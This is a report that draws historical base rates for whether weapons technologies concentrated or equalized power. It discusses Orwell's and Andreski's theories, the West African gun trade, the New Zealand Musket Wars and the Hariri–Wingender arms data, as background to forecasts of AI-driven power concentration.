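# Have new technologies favoured weaker or stronger actors? Historical base rates and forecasts of AI power concentration

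## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People have long disagreed about whether new technologies strengthen those who already hold power or help weaker parties catch up. The dispute began with weapons and later spread to factory machines, computers and the internet. It now matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because forecasters who worry that AI will leave power in very few hands often appeal to the history of earlier technologies, as do those who doubt it. Their arguments depend on getting that history right. For example, *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) explains the rise of modern democracy largely by rulers' need for big armies and educated workers, and then argues that automation could remove both needs.

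### Cheap weapons and costly weapons

The best-known general rule comes from George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945. Orwell argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. If almost anyone could build an atomic bomb, he reasoned, the distinction between great and small states would disappear and the state's hold over the individual would weaken. But President Truman's remarks suggested that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort required, so Orwell expected the bomb to have the opposite effect.

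Orwell thought the musket made the success of the American and French revolutions possible because workshops almost anywhere could produce it. The breech-loading rifle, which a soldier loads from the rear of the barrel, was more complicated, but scores of countries could still produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, Orwell wrote, every advance in military technique favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the backward one. He counted five states able to wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945. He allowed for exceptions to the rule, and he held that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only while nobody has an answer to it.

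Versions of the idea are much older. Aristotle argued in *Politics* that a strong oligarchy is likely where the land suits cavalry, because the inhabitants depend on horsemen for their safety and only rich men can afford horses. He associated heavy infantry, which also suited the rich better than the poor, with a second form of oligarchy, and called light-armed troops and the navy "wholly democratic". Hariri and Wingender (2025) summarize him a little differently in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, associating infantry with moderate democracy. Both versions make sense, because heavy infantry draws on more of the population than cavalry does but less than light troops and rowers do. Whether it broadens power therefore depends on which force it replaces.

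The sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned the idea into a theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to the History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he held that military organization shapes society mainly by determining who has "naked power", the ability to use violence. Hariri and Wingender report his view that cheap rifles made mass conscription technically possible, which in turn pushed states towards wider political rights. Later scholars added that tanks and aircraft weakened this pressure by making the mass army obsolete. Andreski also thought that power concentrates when attack has the advantage over defence and disperses when defence has it. A cheap weapon that mainly helped attackers would therefore be democratic by Orwell's rule but would concentrate power according to Andreski.

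### From examples to a base rate

All of these writers argue from examples, which are hard to use as tests of a rule. No single counterexample can refute a rule that allows exceptions, and writers who already believe the rule tend to remember the cases that fit it. We can also usually learn from an example who won, but not whether the winner did better than it would have without the technology. The American colonists won with muskets, for example, but the British had muskets too, and France sent the colonists soldiers, ships and money.

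Orwell's forecast has a mixed record. He guessed correctly that the owners of the bomb would avoid using it on one another. He also expected two or three unconquerable super-states to divide the world, perhaps for a very long time. Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), observed that Orwell had not considered what happens when one of them collapses, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which were not among the industrial powers of 1945, have since built nuclear weapons. Andreski, writing in 1954, thought that technical and military conditions made world rule by a single state "fully possible". No state has achieved it, but this counts only somewhat against him because he was describing a possibility and gave no date.

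A more disciplined way to use history is to collect past cases similar enough to a new case to help predict it, and count how often the outcome occurred. Forecasters call these cases a reference class, and the frequency of the outcome among them the base rate. Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that a new kitchen will take three weeks. The homeowner could study the builder's plan or ask the builder's last twenty customers. If fifteen of them waited more than five weeks, the base rate for a wait that long is 75%. The homeowner may still expect a quicker job, but now has to say why and how much those reasons should move the estimate.

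Counting cases means including the awkward ones as well as the famous ones. It still requires judgement about which kitchens are similar enough to count. Historical technologies are much less alike than kitchens, and computing a base rate from them also requires deciding what counts as one case and how to score a mixed result.

### Whose power, against whose

In this report, the stronger actor is the side with more of the relevant resources, such as soldiers, money, territory or market share, before the technology arrives. The weaker actor is the side with less. A technology favours an actor if that actor does better against its rival than it would have without the technology, regardless of who owns the technology. A technology concentrates power if it widens the gap between stronger and weaker actors, and equalizes power if it narrows the gap.

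Orwell's rule, and most later appeals to history, run several rivalries together:

- State against state. A technology equalizes here if small states hold their own against large ones more often than before.
- Ruler against subjects. The subjects may be nobles as well as commoners; historians often credit early artillery with strengthening kings, because it could break the walls of a noble's castle.
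- Incumbent against insurgents. The incumbent is the government or occupying power, and an insurgency is a prolonged violent struggle against it by a non-state group that fights mainly by guerrilla methods.
- Large firm against small firm, where the usual measure of strength is market share.
- Rich country against poor country, where the gap is one of income and productivity and need not involve any fighting.

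The atomic bomb shows why the separation matters. Orwell thought it might leave subject peoples and classes with no power to revolt while making the states that owned it military equals. If he was right, the bomb concentrates power between rulers and subjects but equalizes it among its owners, so describing its effect only as concentrating or only as equalizing would be wrong about one of these relationships.

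The worst outcome that forecasters discuss for AI is extreme power concentration, in which one actor or a very small group can decide for everyone else without effective resistance. This would require concentration in more than one rivalry. A government with absolute power at home but strong foreign rivals would fall short of it, and so would a state that dominated its neighbours but whose citizens could vote its leaders out.

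### What decides whom a technology favours

Explanations of why a technology helped one side mostly rest on four factors: what it costs to acquire, what skill and organization it needs, how fast rivals copy it, and whether it replaces people whose consent the powerful used to need.

Cost is the one Orwell stressed. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) shows how it could matter even in a society where nobody revolts. It models two hereditary classes, warriors who own the land and peasants who work it. Each adult chooses how many children to have, given their income and the cost of a child, and a warrior's child costs more because it needs weapons and training. The population settles when each class has just enough children to replace itself. Warriors will have that many only if their incomes cover the higher cost, so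 in the long run their economic advantage depends on the extra cost of arming and training a child. Taking a larger share of the harvest raises their incomes only temporarily, because the number of warriors then grows until income per head falls back to where it was.

In this model, when arms become more expensive, the ratio of warriors to peasants falls and each warrior's advantage over a peasant grows. The economists, following Andreski, call this the military participation ratio, and they report that his historical survey found the same pattern. The mechanism fits societies in which families equip their own fighters, but it applies less well to a modern state, where the government buys the weapons.

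The price of a weapon also differs from the price of the destruction it causes. Hariri and Wingender's *The Perils of Modern Arms* points out that tanks and aircraft cost far more apiece than muskets and cannon but cause more destruction per dollar. Their high price keeps them out of subjects' hands, while force becomes cheaper for a government that can afford them.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt an innovation, an army needs both money and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*. In a passage quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he adds that the money and organization an innovation requires affect how fast and how far it spreads, as well as its effect on international politics. These requirements do not necessarily favour the stronger side, since a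 large army with settled habits may have the money but still find the changes hard.

Ease of use, by contrast, tends to favour weaker actors. Sachdeva, in *Suffrage (voting right) and the widespread availability of cheap and easy-to-use firearms*, quotes the historian Carroll Quigley on "amateur weapons", which are cheap and which almost anyone can use after brief training. Quigley thought they generally produced mass armies of citizen-soldiers. According to a summary from Air University Press, Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of political violence, describes the technologies that empower individuals and small groups today as accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, and no longer cutting-edge. The last trait means that a technology can help a small group even when the government has something better.

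A new weapon favours the only side that has it until rivals copy it or find a defence. If they copy it quickly, the first user's lead is short, and the contest again depends on who can field more of the weapon. If they copy it slowly, the longer lead concentrates power when the first user was already the stronger side and equalizes it when the first user was the weaker one.

Consent, by contrast, can matter without any fight between the two sides. In von Knebel's account, rulers with dangerous neighbours needed very large armies of willing soldiers. People wanted something in return for risking their lives, but a ruler could drop a promise of future benefits once the war was over. The vote made such promises credible. Employers' need for educated workers also gave those workers some bargaining power, although von Knebel concedes that schooling brought returns only after decades and that any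 one industrialist gained little from it. If machines do the soldiers' or workers' jobs, rulers or employers lose their reason to bargain, even if people are still as able to riot as before.

Von Knebel doubts that the threat of revolt, Orwell's mechanism, drove democratization. Across the world there is little correlation between a heavily armed citizenry and democracy. Libyan civilians owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and the rebels of 2011 still needed NATO aircraft to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. This is limited evidence against Orwell because he thought the great age of the rifle was over well before 1945, so a weak correlation in recent decades is about what he would have expected. Defenders of the armed-citizen theory reply that an uprising can deter a ruler simply by being hard to put down.

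The consent argument also has a weak point, the link from rifles to mass armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compiled army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, the first year in which railways played a major part in combat, and the size of a country's rail network accounted for much of the increase. They argue that before railways an army mostly lived off the land it marched through, so one numbering in the millions would have starved. They grant that breech-loading rifles made big armies more desirable, and they don't regard their regressions as definitive. But if they are right, the need for ordinary people's consent owed more to railways than to any of the weapons on Orwell's lists.

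### Selection bias, confounders and adoption lag

Selection bias is an error that arises when the cases in a dataset are not typical of the cases one wants to know about. Democracies, for instance, have won an impressive share of their wars, but von Knebel notes that this may be partly because they choose their wars carefully. Their record may therefore overstate their chances in a war they did not choose. Lists of important technologies carry the same risk. They include the musket and the atomic bomb because these seemed to change who held power, and historians write less about inventions that left the balance of power unchanged.

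A confounder is something that affects both the technology and the outcome. Industrialization gave nineteenth-century Western Europe both better guns and a middle class that wanted the vote, so guns would have improved and voting rights expanded together even if neither had affected the other. Comparing countries that industrialized at about the same time but adopted the better guns at different times would help to separate the effect of guns from that of industrialization.

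Adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use by a given country. France was the first to adopt artillery with a recoil mechanism, in 1898, and Germany followed in 1904. Hariri and Wingender, whose data cover 29 arms technologies, count this as a German lag of six years. The measure leaves out intensity of use, meaning how much of the technology a country has. Because of lags, a judgment about which side a technology favours can depend on when it is made. Someone comparing the two armies in 1900 would have concluded that the new gun had widened France's advantage in artillery, while someone comparing them a few years after 1904 might have seen no advantage left.

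## Muskets in West Africa and New Zealand

France's six-year lead over Germany in recoil artillery did Germany little harm because the two countries were at peace throughout. A lead matters more when neighbours are already fighting. In West Africa around 1700 and in New Zealand after 1800, European traders sold firearms to societies that had few or none and did not make their own. Groups with access to a port got guns first, sometimes years before their neighbours.

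### Guns and captives in West Africa

Few guns reached West Africa before the late seventeenth century. The matchlock musket worked badly in the tropics, and the Catholic Church forbade selling firearms to non-Christians. The Dutch, who as Protestants ignored the ban, were the first to sell guns in large numbers. The English followed, and the Portuguese joined in because they feared losing business. The historians David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings estimate that yearly imports rose from 20,000 guns in the 1680s to 200,000 in the 1780s. Exports of captives to the Americas grew over the same period.

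The "gun-slave hypothesis" holds that the gun trade and the slave trade drove each other. The economist Whatley tested it in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (2017; published in *Explorations in Economic History* in 2018), separating four claims that historians had run together. The first is that African sellers simply preferred guns to other goods as payment. The second is that guns made raiders better at capturing people and marching them to the coast. The third is that rulers fought wars for their own reasons, sold the prisoners and spent the proceeds on guns. The fourth is that the second and third processes could feed each other in a cycle. The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn had described this cycle in 1974 as an arms race. A state without muskets could hardly defend itself, it could get muskets only by exporting something, and the only export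 in great demand was people.

Whatley uses yearly figures for the British trade from 1699 to 1807. The Transatlantic Slave Trade Database gives the number of captives that British ships bought, and British customs records give the value of the goods shipped to Africa. Customs clerks valued goods at fixed prices, mostly those of 1699, so changes in the figures reflect changes in quantity. The records don't list guns separately, so Whatley used gunpowder. Gunpowder has some advantages as a measure because it was more uniform than guns, it spoiled quickly in humid air, and guns were useless without it. The gunpowder and captive series have a correlation of 0.80, but any two series that grew over the century would correlate, so the test has to be based on timing.

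Whatley estimated the long-run relationship among gunpowder, captives and total cargo, then checked what happened after years when gunpowder shipments were higher than that relationship predicted. When gunpowder was 10% above its expected level, British purchases of captives rose by about 1.2% the next year. This estimate is imprecise (p = 0.20), partly because British powder helped to capture people whom French or Portuguese merchants then bought. Whatley also tried giving gunpowder less weight in years when Britain had a smaller share of trade at its main ports, which raised the estimate to 1.5% and brought it close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). But Britain's share also rises when British ships buy more captives, so the weighted gunpowder measure may partly reflect captive purchases themselves.

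The evidence for the reverse direction is stronger. A 10% rise in captive exports was followed a year later by almost 9% more gunpowder, and by further increases over the next two years.

Perhaps any extra imports, not just weapons, led to more captives, since the same African elites dominated both trades. To test this, Whatley repeated the analysis with 17 other goods in place of gunpowder and concluded that the gunpowder result survived. The results are more mixed than that, because four of the 17 goods also had positive and statistically significant estimates. One of them, wrought iron, supports the hypothesis that weapons mattered, because the scholars who digitized the customs records think it included firearms. The other three were glass, miscellaneous manufactures and a residual class of textiles. Glass and miscellaneous manufactures were significant at a stricter level than gunpowder.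 Whatley suggests that African bead makers may have used the glass, but that doesn't explain how glass could have helped anyone capture people.

Whatley also looked for changes in gunpowder shipments that were unrelated to African demand. British government orders for powder collapsed at the end of each war, leaving mills with spare capacity and a product that was costly to store, so they sold it cheaply for Africa. Using this spare capacity to predict shipments, Whatley found that 10% more gunpowder led to almost 2% more captives the next year. Spare capacity is a weak predictor, though, with an F-statistic of 7.2 in one version and 3.8 in the other, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Peace also reopened the Atlantic to shipping, which could have increased the slave trade even if gunpowder had no effect. Whatley's control for total cargo solves only part of this problem.

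Whatley writes that a 1% increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50% over five years, but the study's graphs and tables fit a rise of about 0.5%.

Many historians had found the hypothesis too simple, and Whatley quotes them. John Thornton argued that African states wanted more guns because they were building larger armies, for complicated internal reasons, and that European weapons did not provoke more warfare. David Northrup accepted that gun imports closely tracked slave exports, but thought the hypothesis missed the complexity of African politics. He also thought that most guns in the Bight of Biafra, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, went to ordinary people for hunting, self-defence and funerals. Guns were also effective for defence, especially behind walls. Thornton's account fits the better-supported half of Whatley's cycle, in which sales of captives paid for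 guns. It does not explain the other half, in which extra gunpowder came before extra captives, but the evidence for that is borderline.

The study counts people shipped, which doesn't show which African states gained, so Whatley relies on historians' accounts for that. In the late seventeenth century, the state of Denkyira was expanding inland from the Gold Coast and selling captives and gold for guns. Several Akan clans formed the Asante confederation to protect themselves from it. Asante won its independence in 1701, largely by getting firearms and cutting off Denkyira's supply. By 1750 it claimed most of present-day Ghana and stopped arms from passing to its northern territories. Guns helped a weaker party overthrow a stronger one and then helped the winner dominate others. Whatley's statistics don't test this account, however, because British traders did not dominate the Gold Coast.

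### The Musket Wars

The Bay of Islands, in the far north of New Zealand, was the most popular port for European ships. This gave the local iwi (tribe), Ngāpuhi, a near monopoly of the early gun trade (Hepburn-Roper, 2022, *Firearms on the fringe of empire*). The guns did not help at first. In 1807 or 1808 Ngāpuhi took muskets into battle against their rivals Ngāti Whātua, who ambushed them with traditional hand weapons while they were reloading. Hongi Hika survived but lost two brothers. By 1815 he led his people and believed that muskets would work if enough men had them, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*.

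Around 1820 a musket could cost 200 baskets of potatoes, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*. Hongi paid for muskets with captives' labour. A raid down the east coast in 1818 destroyed 50 villages and brought back some 2,000 people, whom he put to work preparing flax to trade for guns. As in West Africa, captives taken with guns were used to obtain more guns, but here the captives produced the export instead of being exported themselves. In 1820 Hongi travelled to England and met George IV, and on the way home he exchanged most of the king's gifts in Sydney for 300 muskets.

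A force needed few guns against enemies who had none. Bentley (1997), in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, reports that a Ngāpuhi force of 800 men in 1818 carried only 35. A warrior from an 1819 expedition recalled that three marksmen shot defenders who had climbed their towers to throw stones, and the rest of the village then lost heart. Most of the guns were cheap, inaccurate models made for export, and Bentley attributes these early victories mainly to surprise and shock. Later opponents stood their ground, as when Ngāti Pāoa, with about 100 muskets against Hongi's 1,000, charged and drove his men back in 1821. Hongi then counter-attacked in a wedge formation and broke their ranks.

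Ngāpuhi's lead in muskets lasted from about 1818 to 1825. Other iwi bought muskets and rebuilt their pā (fortified villages) to withstand gunfire, and the fighting reached a stalemate. Large battles became rare within a few years of Hongi's death in 1828. Yet Hepburn-Roper found from Sydney's shipping records that traders sent more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand in the 1830s, compared with an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 held by Ngāpuhi in 1821. The unequal distribution of guns seems to have mattered more than their number, although exhaustion and European diseases also helped to end the wars.

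Nobody knows how many people died. Bentley gives a figure of 20,000, and according to NZHistory, the New Zealand culture ministry's history website, the toll may have exceeded 18,000 in a population of perhaps 100,000. Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, estimate about 700 deaths a year from warfare between 1810 and 1840, which gives a similar total. They compare this with some 4,000 deaths a year from all causes and conclude that disease did more damage. Victoria University of Wellington's *Ongoing endeavour to establish NZ's 1769 population* (2019) notes that estimates range from 300 to 2,000 war deaths a year, cover different periods and often lack a definition of what they count. Over thirty years, that range would give between 9,000 and 60,000 deaths.

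The effects on land are clearer. Bentley counts forty major migrations, which emptied large areas before European settlers arrived and led to later disputes over who owned the land. A balance of arms on the mainland did not protect people elsewhere. In 1835 two mainland groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the Chatham Islands and devastated the Moriori, who were pacifists.

The historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars would have happened without muskets, because they were about custom and old grievances. She accepts that muskets made them more destructive. Her argument explains why the wars began, but not who won them or how many died. Ballara and James Belich also point to potatoes, whose surpluses fed war parties on long campaigns. Iwi also traded potatoes for muskets, which makes potatoes a confounder. Iwi with large harvests could have fought further from home and bought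 more guns even if the guns had made little difference.

### A temporary lead

The New Zealand case suggests that a temporary lead among near-equals can do lasting harm before the technology spreads and restores the balance, a pattern worth testing on other technologies. Ngāpuhi were not clearly stronger than their neighbours before they gained their lead, as their defeat by Ngāti Whātua showed. In 1823 the musket would have seemed to concentrate power, but by 1835 the mainland iwi might have seemed about as evenly matched as before. Judging the musket only by that later balance would overlook the people who had died or lost their land.

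If the pattern is right, the danger depends on how much damage the leader can do before rivals catch up, which depends partly on how many sellers there are. In the Marquesas Islands, a single musket once bought a ton of sandalwood, but by 1817 American ships had supplied so many muskets that an English trader could find no buyers.

These cases can't show how often such a lead causes disaster, because historians study them for their dramatic outcomes. Bentley lists Hawaii, Tonga, Tahiti and Samoa as other places where the gun trade led to war, but such a list leaves out any society that acquired guns without going to war. Even in New Zealand, Ngāpuhi used muskets for salutes, funerals and hunting for most of the decade after their first defeat, with only a few skirmishes.

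Some leads last far longer than seven years. Gunpowder weapons originated in China, yet by the eighteenth century Europeans dominated the technology. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes this to a tournament among European rulers. The prize was large and spending more raised the odds of winning it, so rulers spent heavily, and their armies improved their weapons by using them. The conditions for this included frequent war, heavy military spending and reliance on gunpowder, according to a summary by the economist Dietz Vollrath quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. China collected little tax and concentrated on defence against nomads, so it did not invest in gunpowder as consistently. On this account, copying a weapon once is not enough to close a gap if the leader keeps improving it. Hoffman told Caltech Magazine that gunpowder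 "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence", and the History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* reports that Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the military part of this explanation. In *Myths of military revolution* he argues that the innovations that transformed war within Europe were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. He says that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. His book *Empires of the Weak* develops the argument. Times Higher Education's review of it notes that many colonies began as private ventures and that trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of local rulers such as the Mughals. The publisher's summary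 adds disease in the Americas and many land-based states' indifference to sea power as reasons for European expansion. Hoffman's 84 percent runs to 1914, so it includes a century of industrial weapons that Sharman's argument does not cover. The two disagree about the three centuries before that, when Europeans had good guns but, if Sharman is right, seldom had the armies to conquer a strong Asian or African state.

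## Industrial weapons in the hands of governments, 1816–2023

Factories took over the making of weapons between about 1815 and 1914, the century that Sharman's argument leaves out. The evidence also improves from about 1815 on, because governments, arms makers and foreign observers left records of who had bought what. The Correlates of War project, which compiles data on states and their wars since 1816, now publishes a year-by-year record of which governments had which weapons. The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender built this record at the University of Copenhagen and have used it to study wars between states and the survival of dictatorships.

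### Twenty-nine weapons

Hariri and Wingender define an arms technology as a piece of equipment explicitly designed to kill. This excludes training and tactics, as well as radar and armoured personnel carriers, whose main purpose is not to kill. They limited the data to conventional weapons, which excludes the atomic bomb, Orwell's main example. They dropped warships because landlocked countries have no use for them. They also dropped weapons that governments rarely use at home, such as ballistic missiles, because they began the project to study repression.

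That left 29 technologies in seven groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. Deciding which improvements deserved their own entry took repeated meetings with military historians and officers. An improvement had to raise effectiveness on some measurable criterion, such as range or rate of fire, and armies had to adopt it widely. The breech-loading rifle qualified easily. Soldiers could fire it three to five times as fast as the muzzle-loaders of the day and reload it lying down. Requiring wide adoption makes sense for a study of repression, but it excludes weapons that disappointed their buyers, so the list can't be used to estimate how often a new weapon makes no difference.

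*Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), a journal article by the same two researchers, raises the total to 31 technologies in eight groups, now including ballistic missiles. The results below come from the earlier lists of 29.

The data show whether a government used a weapon in a given year, but not how many it had, because sources rarely mention quantities before the twentieth century. Hariri and Wingender think this loses little, because one organization decides for a whole army and wants standard equipment, so a new weapon usually replaces the old one quickly. Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and within five years had made two million, enough for every soldier. The argument is convincing for rifles but weaker for tanks and aircraft, since a country with a dozen tanks scores the same as a country with thousands. Studies of armies fighting insurgents count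 vehicles per soldier instead, because intensity of use matters a good deal in those wars.

Hariri and Wingender compare whole arsenals by counting the technologies that a country uses or has replaced with something better in the same group, so a country with automatic machine guns also gets credit for the older hand-cranked kind. The count ranks countries correctly if they all adopt weapons in the same order, which is roughly but not always true. It also gives a supersonic jet the same weight as the Minié rifle of 1849, whose new bullet made rifling practical for ordinary soldiers. Hariri and Wingender answer that anyone who measures democracy or government effectiveness faces the same weighting problem, and that other researchers can choose their own weights.

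Hariri and Wingender drew on about 500 sources, including declassified reports on foreign armies, the sales registers of firms such as Colt and Krupp, newspaper stories about arms deals and old statistical yearbooks. Only 0.4 percent of the 473,309 data points are missing, most of them for Latin America in the nineteenth century. The sources are slightly less complete than that figure suggests, because some entries rest on assumptions. For example, they assume that every state had magazine rifles and machine guns by 1945, and that every state that became independent after 1990 had assault rifles. They also ignore cases in which a country gives up weapons. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1949 and kept only the small arms of its police, but they still count it as having the weapons it gave up.

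### How fast the weapons spread

For most of the weapons, a few governments bought first, the majority followed once the weapon had proved effective, and a few held out. The share of states that had the weapon therefore rose along an S-shaped curve.

The breech-loading rifle has the steepest of the five adoption curves that Hariri and Wingender plot. Prussia accepted it for service in 1841 and began issuing it to soldiers in 1848, but for years only a few of Prussia's allies followed. The rifle then helped Prussia defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 only a few states were still without it. Prussia seems to have kept its lead for so long because other states weren't sure the rifle was worth having until they saw those victories.

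Artillery with a recoil mechanism, early tanks and the first jet fighters spread more slowly, and none of them reached every state within fifty years. Hariri and Wingender attribute this mainly to price. A small country that can't afford tanks may rely on a strong ally or a remote location instead. Armed drones have followed a similar adoption curve so far, but the first dates only from 1995.

To find out which countries adopt weapons early, they ran a regression on 1,064 country-technology pairs, excluding pairs in which the country never adopted the weapon. The table shows how many years each characteristic brought adoption forward. The last column removes whatever stayed constant about each country over time, so it mainly compares each country with itself.

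| Characteristic of the country | Considered alone | All five together | Compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's first appearance | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopted the weapon within ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Material capabilities above the world median | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Income per head above the world median | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3 (not significant) |
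| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |

"Material capabilities" is an index of population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending, which is close to what "stronger actor" means in a contest between states. Stronger states got new weapons about five years sooner than weaker ones that were similar in other respects, and richer states led poorer ones by about as much. These averages include only countries that adopted the weapons. The countries that never bought tanks or jets were often small or poor, so the true advantage of strong states is probably larger for expensive weapons than the table suggests.

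Wealth may still matter despite the result in the last column, because countries' rankings in wealth and strength changed too little for the regression to show much about their effect. The danger countries faced did change, and governments bought sooner when they were fighting or when a neighbour had just rearmed. The New Zealand tribes did the same when they copied Ngāpuhi. But new weapons may also cause war. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a situation in which one side attacks to stop the other from getting a new technology. In the model, when only one side has the weapon, war is more likely if the other side getting it would cause a larger and more lasting shift in power.

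### Victory in wars between states

Hariri and Wingender next compared the two sides' scores in the year before each of 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. They used the best-armed state's score when several states started a war together or several were attacked, and they counted a draw as half a victory.

The state that started the war won 70 percent of the time. Initiators with superior arms won 89 percent of their wars, and initiators with inferior arms won 50 percent, so better-armed states won only half of the wars that worse-armed states started against them. If better-armed and worse-armed states had each started half of the wars, these figures would imply that the better-armed side won about 70 percent of all the wars.

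The 39-point difference between 89 and 50 percent partly reflects other things that well-armed states tend to have. It fell to 29 points when Hariri and Wingender controlled for which side had greater material capabilities, to 34 when they controlled for which side was a democracy, and to 22 when they controlled for both. Adding a measure of which side acquired more new technologies during the war raised it back to 34. The income data cover both sides in only 67 of the wars, but superior arms remained statistically significant in that smaller group. Democracies' advantage over autocracies was only 12 or 13 points, at the edge of significance, and would have looked larger without the control for arms. So part of democracies' good record in war, which von Knebel suspected was partly due to careful choice, seems to come from their better weapons.

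The version that includes only arms and resources gives a rough idea of how much each mattered. An initiator behind in both had an estimated 43 percent chance of winning. Being ahead only in resources raised the chance to 67 percent, being ahead only in arms raised it to 72 percent, and being ahead in both raised it to 96 percent. If these numbers are about right, better weapons could more than make up for a poorer country's lack of men and steel. But poorer countries seldom had the better weapons, so industrial arms more often added to the advantages of states that were already ahead.

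These wars are weaker evidence about the effect of weapons than they appear, mainly because states choose their wars. A government that expects to lose does not usually attack, so the worse-armed states that attacked must often have had some other advantage, such as surprise, a good position or an enemy busy elsewhere. Their 50 percent success rate therefore overstates how well an average badly armed state would do if it attacked, which makes weapons look less important than they are.

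Selection also works in the opposite direction. A well-armed state can pick a victim that is weak in ways the statistics don't measure, such as a divided officer corps or an empty treasury, and its victory is then attributed to its weapons. Some very unequal contests never reach the sample because the weaker state gives in without a fight, even though superior arms plainly mattered. Because these effects bias the estimate in opposite directions, it is hard to say whether 0.22 is too high or too low. Hariri and Wingender present the result as a correlation and leave causation for later work.

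The side that acquired more arms during a war was 26 percentage points more likely to win, but part of this gap may arise because a state that is winning finds it easier to borrow money and buy weapons.

The list of wars is also in some doubt. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked 95 wars from the Correlates of War data against the project's own rules. They found that more than 30 percent needed a change to at least one key entry: whether there was a war at all, who took part, who started it or how it ended. They also split the world wars and other many-sided wars into smaller ones, since a state can win against one enemy and lose to another. Corrections on that scale could noticeably change a result based on 103 cases, and repeating the analysis with the revised list would be more useful than adding another control variable.

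### Dictators and resistance movements

The second half of the evidence concerns rulers and their subjects. Here Hariri and Wingender combined their data with a list of resistance campaigns since 1900 and looked at what happened to autocracies in the five years before and after such a campaign began. (How often the campaigns succeed overall, and why, is a separate question in which weapons are only one factor.)

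They divided the autocracies into a better-armed and a less well-armed half, based on whether each had better or worse arms than expected given its income per head, the year and its own usual level of weaponry. They adjusted for income because richer countries have more advanced weapons and may also face more demand for political reform. A poor dictatorship with jet fighters would count as well armed on this measure, but a rich one with the same jets might not.

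In the less well-armed half, democratization was about 15 percentage points more likely one year after resistance began than one year before, and it remained more likely than before through the fifth year. In the better-armed half, the increase after one year was small and not statistically significant, and there was almost none after that.

A longer count, starting in 1816, shows the same pattern. Democratization was twice as frequent in the less well-armed half of autocracies as in the better-armed half, though the two halves were always equal in number. Most of the difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989. Hariri and Wingender say only that the relationship may have been different during the Cold War. One possible reason is that the United States and the Soviet Union each protected friendly dictators with money and sometimes troops, which would have made a dictator's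 own arsenal less important.

People choose when to rebel much as states choose when to attack, so selection is a problem here as well. Where the government has tanks and helicopters, many people who would otherwise protest stay at home, and the movements that do begin may be unusually large or determined. Since even these movements achieved little, the weapons may help governments more than the result suggests. But a government already determined to keep power by any means may buy more weapons for that reason, and it would be hard to remove even if it had only old rifles.

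### Are the weapons the cause?

Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tried to separate these explanations using panel data on all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. They needed an instrument, meaning something that changes a country's stock of weapons and affects its chance of becoming a democracy only through that change. They used the weapons of other countries, with nearby countries counting for more.

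New weapons come from a few places and spread outwards, partly along routes that no single buyer controls. If two dictators are equally determined to stay in power, the one whose neighbours have just bought armoured vehicles is likely to get them sooner, because of geography rather than anything about the regime. Comparing countries by the part of their arsenal that geography predicts should therefore remove the effect of the ruler's determination. If countries with more weapons for this reason still democratize less, the weapons are probably responsible.

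According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, an autocracy with the most advanced arms was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become a democracy in any given year than one with the least advanced. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* (2024) puts the difference over ten years at 14 points. These are substantial effects on a rare event, but they compare the two extremes, so the effect of a typical difference in weapons is smaller. Popular uprisings contributed to two in three democratizations between 1820 and 2010, according to the university's summary, so a technology that can stop uprisings closes off the most common route to democracy.

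The instrument works only if neighbours' weapons have no other influence on a country's politics, but they could have several. After 1945 the Soviet Union supplied its neighbours in Eastern Europe with weapons and also kept their communist governments in power, by invading Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Modern weapons and dictatorship went together there, but the Soviet army did more than local tanks to keep the dictatorships in power. Other influences would bias the estimate the other way. Countries near Western Europe got weapons early and were also more exposed to democratic ideas, which would hide part of any harmful effect of weapons.

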